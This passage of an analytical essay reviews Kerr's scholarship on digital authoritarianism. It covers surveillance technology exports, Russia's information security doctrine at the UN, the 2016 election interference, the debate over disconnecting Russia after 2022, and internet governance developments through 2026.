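Governments can also buy surveillance technology without copying anyone's laws. In *Geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption*, Peterson and Hoffman (2022) described a market with suppliers in many countries. China was arguably the leading exporter of complete AI surveillance systems. Huawei had sold "safe city" projects, which combine cameras, databases and police command centres, to more than 100 places, and Chinese companies sometimes offered equipment in Latin America cheaply or free. Clearview AI in the United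 States, Oosto in Israel, Bosch in Germany and NtechLab in Russia also sold surveillance technology, and American companies made much of the underlying hardware. European firms had sold to repressive governments before. Under Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's security services spied on journalists with technology from the French company Amesys.

Recorded Future's *State Digital Surveillance Risk Landscape* describes how governments now combine spyware, AI-powered public security systems and biometric data to build detailed profiles of individuals.

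Internal documents leaked from Geedge Networks in September 2025 provided unusually direct evidence that a Chinese company was exporting systems that inspect internet traffic. Fang Binxing, an architect of China's Great Firewall, co-founded the company. InterSecLab, a research group that analysed the leak, found contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one country it could not identify. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall*, the clients use Geedge's products to watch users, filter content, block VPNs and shut down access for chosen targets. In Myanmar the equipment can reportedly monitor 81 million connections at once.

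Even this Chinese system had Western connections. European companies aided the exports, according to a media investigation republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). The French group Thales replied that its product had "nothing to do with the surveillance function" of Geedge's software. In Pakistan, Geedge replaced a monitoring system from Sandvine, a company with Canadian origins, and apparently reused some of its hardware, according to Lantern's summary of the leak.

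### Buying a tool without adopting a political model

In 2017 Huawei gave the French city of Valenciennes 240 cameras capable of facial recognition. Peterson and Hoffman report that the city does not use all their features because French law bans real-time facial recognition. Myanmar's capital, Naypyidaw, has 335 Huawei cameras, and when the army took power again it removed legal protections against warrantless searches and surveillance. The cameras therefore became more dangerous even though the technology had not changed. In both cities, the risk to residents depended heavily on the law and on who was in power.

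Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* takes the contrary view that governments which adopt Geedge's system also come to share Beijing's idea of normal internet governance. But it also notes that the company's foreign clients already had long records of surveillance and censorship, so they may have bought from China because they already shared its aims. To show that the purchase changed their outlook, researchers would need evidence that a government later adopted Chinese ideas it would otherwise have rejected.

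Kazakhstan has a Russian-style interception system with Russian components, monitoring centres that Israeli firms helped build, and Chinese filtering technology. In 2021 journalists also found a list of 2,000 Kazakhs who were likely targets of Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. The government seems to buy whatever it finds useful rather than choose suppliers out of loyalty to a Russian or Chinese model.

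A buyer may still become dependent on its supplier. Geedge's employees in China manage clients' systems remotely, and the company has shared data on internet users in the clients' countries with students at a Chinese research laboratory, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). Recorded Future believes Russia can probably also access SORM systems abroad, but it infers this from the suppliers' ties to Russian intelligence rather than from a documented case.

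## What contest over internet governance does she see, and what should democracies do?

Kerr traces much of the international contest over the internet to a disagreement between governments about what it means to keep it secure. Western governments usually mean cybersecurity, the protection of computers, networks and data from theft, spying and sabotage. The Russian government prefers the term information security, which covers all of that and also what people read and write, so that even a critical blog counts as a threat.

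### From a Russian doctrine to the United Nations

Russia submitted the first of many draft UN resolutions on information security in 1998 and adopted an Information Security Doctrine in September 2000, during Vladimir Putin's first year as president. Kerr explains in a chapter of *Cyberspace and Instability*, edited by Chesney, Shires and Smeets (2023), that the doctrine gave officials a basis for treating news and other flows of information as threats to political stability, and large-scale manipulation of information as a form of aggression by another state. The Arab Spring a decade later may have made Russian officials more afraid of the internet, but official policy already treated speech as a matter of national security.

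Neighbouring governments adopted similar language, and Kerr gives examples of how broadly they used it. A 2002 law in Uzbekistan let the state restrict people's access to information to protect them from "negative informational psychological influence". Before Tajikistan's 2006 presidential election, the communications regulator cited information security when it urged internet providers to block sites that undermined state policy. In 2008, Moldovan authorities accused young people of threatening the country's stability and territorial integrity by posting critical comments online.

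Regional organisations then made the idea a basis for joint policy. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) signed an agreement on information security in 2009. The head of the CSTO, the Russian-led military alliance, said at its August 2011 summit that information technology could destabilise a country without soldiers or gunmen. A CSTO adviser later confirmed that the alliance's work covered the "political-ideological area" as well as computer networks.

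In September 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan took the idea to the UN General Assembly as a voluntary International Code of Conduct for Information Security. States that signed up would promise not to use the internet for hostile acts, which many Western officials might have accepted, but also to curb information that undermined other countries' "political, economic, and social stability". Read literally, the second promise could require a democracy to silence an exiled newspaper. The proposal failed to win wide support. In January 2015 all six SCO members at the time submitted a revised version. They apparently hoped for a better reception because the United States had lost some of its authority after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance and Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian nuclear equipment.

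The code also asserted the "sovereign right of states" to decide internet policy. This conflicts with multistakeholder governance, in which engineers, companies, civil society and governments run the internet together. ICANN, a Californian non-profit, coordinates domain names, while engineers in other bodies agree technical standards and private companies own most of the cables. Kerr borrows the political scientist Joseph Nye's term "regime complex" for this loose collection of overlapping institutions, and no single person or body could transfer control of it.

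Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Sudan and the United Arab Emirates proposed changing an international treaty at a telecommunications conference in Dubai in December 2012 (Kerr's article incorrectly places it in Doha). They wanted to give national governments more legal authority over the internet and to give the UN's telecommunications agency a larger role. They withdrew the proposal during the conference, but the United States and dozens of other countries still refused to sign the milder treaty that the conference produced.

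Kerr notes that Western scholars and officials widely saw these efforts as attempts to legitimise censorship. That is a reasonable reading of the sponsors' motives, given how they treated critics at home, but it fits some of their supporters less well. Many poorer countries have few companies or engineers in the multistakeholder bodies, but each has a vote at the UN, so they could want a larger UN role without wanting to censor anyone.

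### How the mismatch left democracies exposed

The United States handled the two sides of the question in separate parts of government. Diplomats promoted "Internet freedom". In January 2010 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, presented it as a human right like freedom of expression, criticised governments that censored the web, and promised to support tools for getting round censorship. The military, which had recognised cyberspace as a domain of conflict in 2004, prepared for attacks on machines. Its planners worried most about a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a sudden attack that would cripple power grids or other critical infrastructure.

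As a result, few people were responsible for asking what Russia's proposals at the UN meant for American defence. According to Kerr's chapter, the US government never thought enough about the question "what if they take this stuff seriously?"

According to Kerr, Russian strategists believed the United States was using information to bring down governments. Their evidence included American support for independent media, the "colour revolutions" that overthrew several post-Soviet leaders in the 2000s, the Arab Spring and Russia's own protests of 2011–12. They responded by developing ways to steer online discussion at home, some of which also worked abroad. Kerr points out that General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, framed a 2013 speech as a response to what he took to be American strategy, though many Americans later read it as a blueprint for Russia's interference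 in the 2016 US election.

The interference, which included hacked documents and fake social media accounts, caught the world's leading cyber power unprepared. A year earlier, a Pentagon advisory board had published a study of how to prepare for surprise attacks, including cyberattacks, but the study did not mention online influence campaigns.

Kerr calls the underlying problem "domain concept misalignment", meaning that two states use similar words for a field of conflict but draw its boundaries in different places. This worsens the security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself look threatening to the other. A state normally knows which of its actions are military. But when states define the domain differently, a government may fund a journalism programme without consulting its armed forces or realising that another government considers this an attack, so any retaliation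 seems unprovoked.

Kerr's argument requires that Russian officials believed Washington was trying to overthrow Putin, whether or not it was. She writes that Washington had mounted no intentional military threat of this kind. The officials' belief is difficult to establish, because a government that wants to silence its critics benefits from calling them foreign agents even if it doesn't believe they are. The doctrine of 2000 is consistent with both real fear and a pretext. Kerr also expects similar surprises to recur as digital technology reaches more areas of life, but she develops only the case of online disinformation in detail. She explains persuasively why the Pentagon was focused elsewhere in that case, but how often the same thing will happen again is much less certain.

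### Why she warns against copying Russia

After 2016 the US military widened its idea of cyber conflict to include trolling. On the day of the November 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command interfered with the Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" in St Petersburg whose staff posed as ordinary social media users.

Kerr considers such changes understandable but risky. Social media companies under pressure to remove disinformation may also delete legitimate speech. New national regulations can burden innovation and divide the internet along borders, and diplomats may negotiate rules that adversaries ignore. If armed forces compete continually over online discussion, they may militarise public debate, and democracies may use the methods they condemn. She adds that technicians, lawyers, diplomats and officers make most of these decisions, although everyone should have a say in how public speech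 is governed.

Kerr argues against democracies imitating Russia partly on practical grounds. They are likely to be worse than Russia at covert manipulation because their laws, institutions and values hinder it. Trying it would also make Russia's conduct look normal, so other governments could do the same with less damage to their reputations.

Paul Ash, New Zealand's cyber coordinator, similarly worried about responses that did as much damage as the disinformation itself, at a symposium transcribed in Brookings' *Technology and the Security of Democratic Societies* (2022). But he also found it useful to compare influence operations with malware, since one works on people's thinking and the other on software. Kerr's argument is a reason to be careful with that comparison, because removing a political message usually restricts someone's speech, while an agency can remove malware from a network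 without doing so.

She recommends that democracies consider defences that make a society harder to manipulate, and responses of a different kind from the attack, before retaliating with the same methods. She also wants diplomats, human rights specialists and military planners to work together. She thinks defence officials should treat digital repression as an early warning. If a government is willing to damage its reputation by openly repressing people online, it probably sees them as a threat to its survival, and it may also be developing tools against what it believes is the same threat abroad. This advice is useful even if the government's stated fear is partly a pretext, because its choice of targets still shows what it wants to protect.

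Closer cooperation has a danger she doesn't fully address. Russian officials already suspect that support for independent media is a form of warfare. If the Pentagon helps plan that support as part of a single strategy, it makes their suspicion more plausible and local activists easier to prosecute as foreign agents. Defence planners could learn from rights specialists without directing their work, and so keep the early warning at less risk to the people who provide it.

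### Should the world have disconnected Russia?

Kerr also urges democracies not to forget the benefits of a globally connected internet. That position became harder to defend in February 2022, when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Ukrainian government called for a "digital blockade" and asked ICANN to remove Russia's ".ru" domain from the domain name system, which computers use to turn website names into numerical addresses. Removal would gradually have stopped addresses ending in ".ru" from working for most people around the world. Russians could still have tried to reach foreign sites, but some major companies that carry traffic between countries were also planning to stop serving Russia.

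ICANN refused, replying that its job was to "ensure that the internet works" and that it should not use its coordinating role to stop the internet from working (Fortune, 2022). If ICANN had agreed, it would have weakened one of the main arguments for multistakeholder governance, that technical bodies don't take sides in political conflicts. Russia and China could then have told other governments that their national domains depended on Western approval.

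In *Runet's Critical Juncture*, Kerr (2022) also warns that companies and governments that disconnected Russia from the global internet to punish it for invading Ukraine would help the Kremlin reach its most technically difficult goal. The Russian government had long been working towards the ability to cut the RuNet, the Russian part of the internet, off from the world in a crisis. It was now blocking Western platforms and punishing people who called the invasion a war, while record numbers of Russians downloaded VPNs to get round the blocks. In an open letter to the Biden administration, internet-rights organisations condemned the invasion but asked the United States and its allies not to cut Russians off, whether deliberately or by accident.

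The Internet Society (2022), a non-profit organisation that promotes an open internet, also warned that disconnection would set a precedent for governments seeking to control access in later wars. It recommended studying the secondary effects that sanctions would have on the internet before imposing them. (Kerr's 2020 CV records that she chaired a working group on privacy and security for the society's San Francisco Bay Area chapter in 2017–18.) Some accidental damage did occur. The Internet Society's *Two Months of War* (2022) reports that several Russian providers lost their connections to important exchange points, where networks pass traffic directly to one another, so their data had to take longer and more expensive routes.

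Ukraine's supporters can reply that sanctions are supposed to hurt. Jammot (2022) reported in *The Battle to Keep Russia's Internet Free* that measures limiting internet access were much more divisive than seizing yachts or cutting off banks. Yet a full disconnection might have hurt Russia more than either. Alena Epifanova, an analyst who studies Russian internet policy, told Fortune that it could cause "a major collapse in the Russian economy". She also thought the government was not ready to separate completely. This complicates the claim that disconnection would have helped the Kremlin, because a government may want to be able to cut itself off for a few days when it chooses and still fear being cut off indefinitely by others.

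Even so, the case against disconnection seems stronger. The economic damage might not have ended the war, while Russians would have lost independent news immediately and their government could have blamed the West. The Council on Foreign Relations later noted that Russia had not severed its ties with the global internet, despite the crackdown. Russians who get round the blocks depend on those ties, because a VPN needs a connection out of the country. Governments can also aim sanctions more precisely, as the EU did when it sanctioned executives of SORM manufacturers.

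### Using the pressures on each government

In her 2023 essay, Kerr suggests building foreign policy on the digital dictator's dilemma, the trade-off between the political risk of an open internet and the drawbacks of restricting it. If outsiders understand what drives a government to repress and what restrains it, they can design better ways to limit repression. She warns against dividing the world simply into democracies and autocracies, because that hides differences policy could exploit. The essay is short, and she does not say which measures would suit which government.

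Some implications for democracies follow from her model, even if she doesn't spell them out. Public criticism should work better against a hybrid regime that wants to pass for a democracy than against a government that has stopped pretending to be one. Warnings from investors should matter more to a small country than to one with a large market and its own technology companies.

In Russia by 2026, the most promising pressure on the government probably came from within the country. ZOiS (2026), a German research centre on Eastern Europe, cites an index in which internet regulation caused Russians the most anxiety, about five times as much as drone attacks, which came second. Loyal politicians and military bloggers were complaining too. *Russia's new digital authoritarianism* (2026), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), finds that the pursuit of control was undermining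 the performance and reliability of the country's digital infrastructure. On Kerr's logic, foreign governments should make these harms more visible and help people get round the blocks, but avoid any measure that lets the Kremlin blame the disruption on them. So far, however, the government hasn't changed course, and Putin's spokesman has defended the restrictions as legal and essential for citizens' security.

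Kerr has written less about what democracies should do about AI. In 2018 she expected Russia to use the same AI tools for propaganda at home and abroad. Combined with her later advice about early warnings, this suggests that Western governments should watch how Russia uses AI on its own population and prepare for the same methods in foreign influence campaigns. In 2020 she also worked on AI policy more generally, joining an OECD group on trustworthy AI and publishing *Toward Trustworthy and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Policy Development* with Raj Madhavan, Amanda Corcos and Benjamin Isaacoff. They call policy and governance "paramount" to gaining the benefits of AI while limiting its risks, which is a broad principle rather than a plan for dealing with authoritarian governments.

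Russia has meanwhile begun to apply its idea of information security to AI. In July 2026 Putin signed a law covering AI models with at least one billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), a low threshold by current standards. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, the law brings AI models into the censorship system, and rules on which large models count as "sovereign" or "national" will take effect in March 2027. Russian models lag behind American and Chinese ones, but Moscow can tell foreign governments that its systems let them shape answers more freely around their own political preferences and rely less on Western companies. It made much the same offer with the code of conduct, when it promised governments more control over what their citizens read.

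### When democracies use the same tools

Russia and China can answer Western criticism by pointing out that democracies also spy on people online, restrict speech and sell surveillance technology. This reply is weaker against Kerr because she often judges practices rather than types of government. Her wider term, digital illiberalism, can apply to a democracy. In 2018 she also adopted Marlies Glasius and Marcus Michaelsen's distinction between two kinds of practice that an elected government can engage in: illiberal practices, which violate people's autonomy, dignity and rights, and authoritarian practices, which prevent the public from holding those in power to account.

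Snowden's disclosures show why accountability matters. They revealed that the US National Security Agency had secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled the programme unlawful, and Congress ended it in that form. Russians have no comparable remedy against SORM, whose searches leave no log. But Americans could challenge the programme effectively only after someone broke the law to reveal it, so their institutions deserve only part of the credit for ending it.

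Some conflicts took place in public, such as the 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI. The FBI obtained a court order for Apple to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. Kerr wrote with several colleagues about what the dispute meant for multistakeholder governance, according to her CV. Commercial spyware is harder to supervise because its buyers and sellers usually don't disclose its targets. In early 2025 WhatsApp said that about 90 users, including journalists, had been targets of spyware from Paragon, an Israeli company that presented itself as a supplier to democracies.

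Democracies have also come closer to the Russian view that content can be a security threat. In March 2022 the EU banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik for spreading propaganda in support of the invasion of Ukraine. The ban differed from Russian practice in important ways, since the EU published its reasons and RT's French branch could challenge the ban in court, where it lost. But the EU still restricted media on security grounds, which makes it harder to argue that information security is an altogether illegitimate concept. Democracies would do better to defend the safeguards: narrow rules, published reasons and independent courts. They can't do so convincingly while their own agencies use spyware in secret or their companies sell it to governments without independent courts.

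### The contest since 2025

In 2024, Russia achieved at the UN part of what it had failed to achieve with the codes of conduct. The General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime, after negotiations that Russia had proposed and the United States and the EU had initially opposed. Russia had wanted it to cover crimes such as extremism. The final text concentrates on offences such as hacking, online fraud and child sexual abuse, so it is much narrower than the information security doctrine. But it also requires states to help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime that carries a sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups fear that governments will use this to pursue critics abroad, although states can refuse requests in some circumstances. Russia, China and the EU signed the convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States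 did not.

Multistakeholder governance did better in December 2025, when the General Assembly completed its 20-year review of the agreements on how governments and others should share responsibility for the internet, and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. The forum brings together governments, companies, engineers and campaigners but can't make binding decisions, so making it permanent protects a place for discussion more than it settles who has power.

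The largest change was in the United States. In April 2025 the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation, which it accused of censoring Americans. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments founded the year after Clinton's speech to promote the same ideas. The administration still spoke of online freedom, but directed much of its criticism at European regulation. In December 2025 it barred a former EU commissioner and four campaigners from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor.

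Kerr's advice depends on Washington wanting to defend a shared idea of internet freedom and having diplomats whose work it can coordinate with military planning. The closures and withdrawals make both conditions more doubtful. They also deepen the disagreement over internet freedom that, according to Kerr's 2023 essay, had already let governments ignore the norm with fewer consequences. European governments can still apply sanctions, fund tools for evading censorship and defend the multistakeholder bodies, but they would do so while disagreeing with the United States over what counts as censorship.
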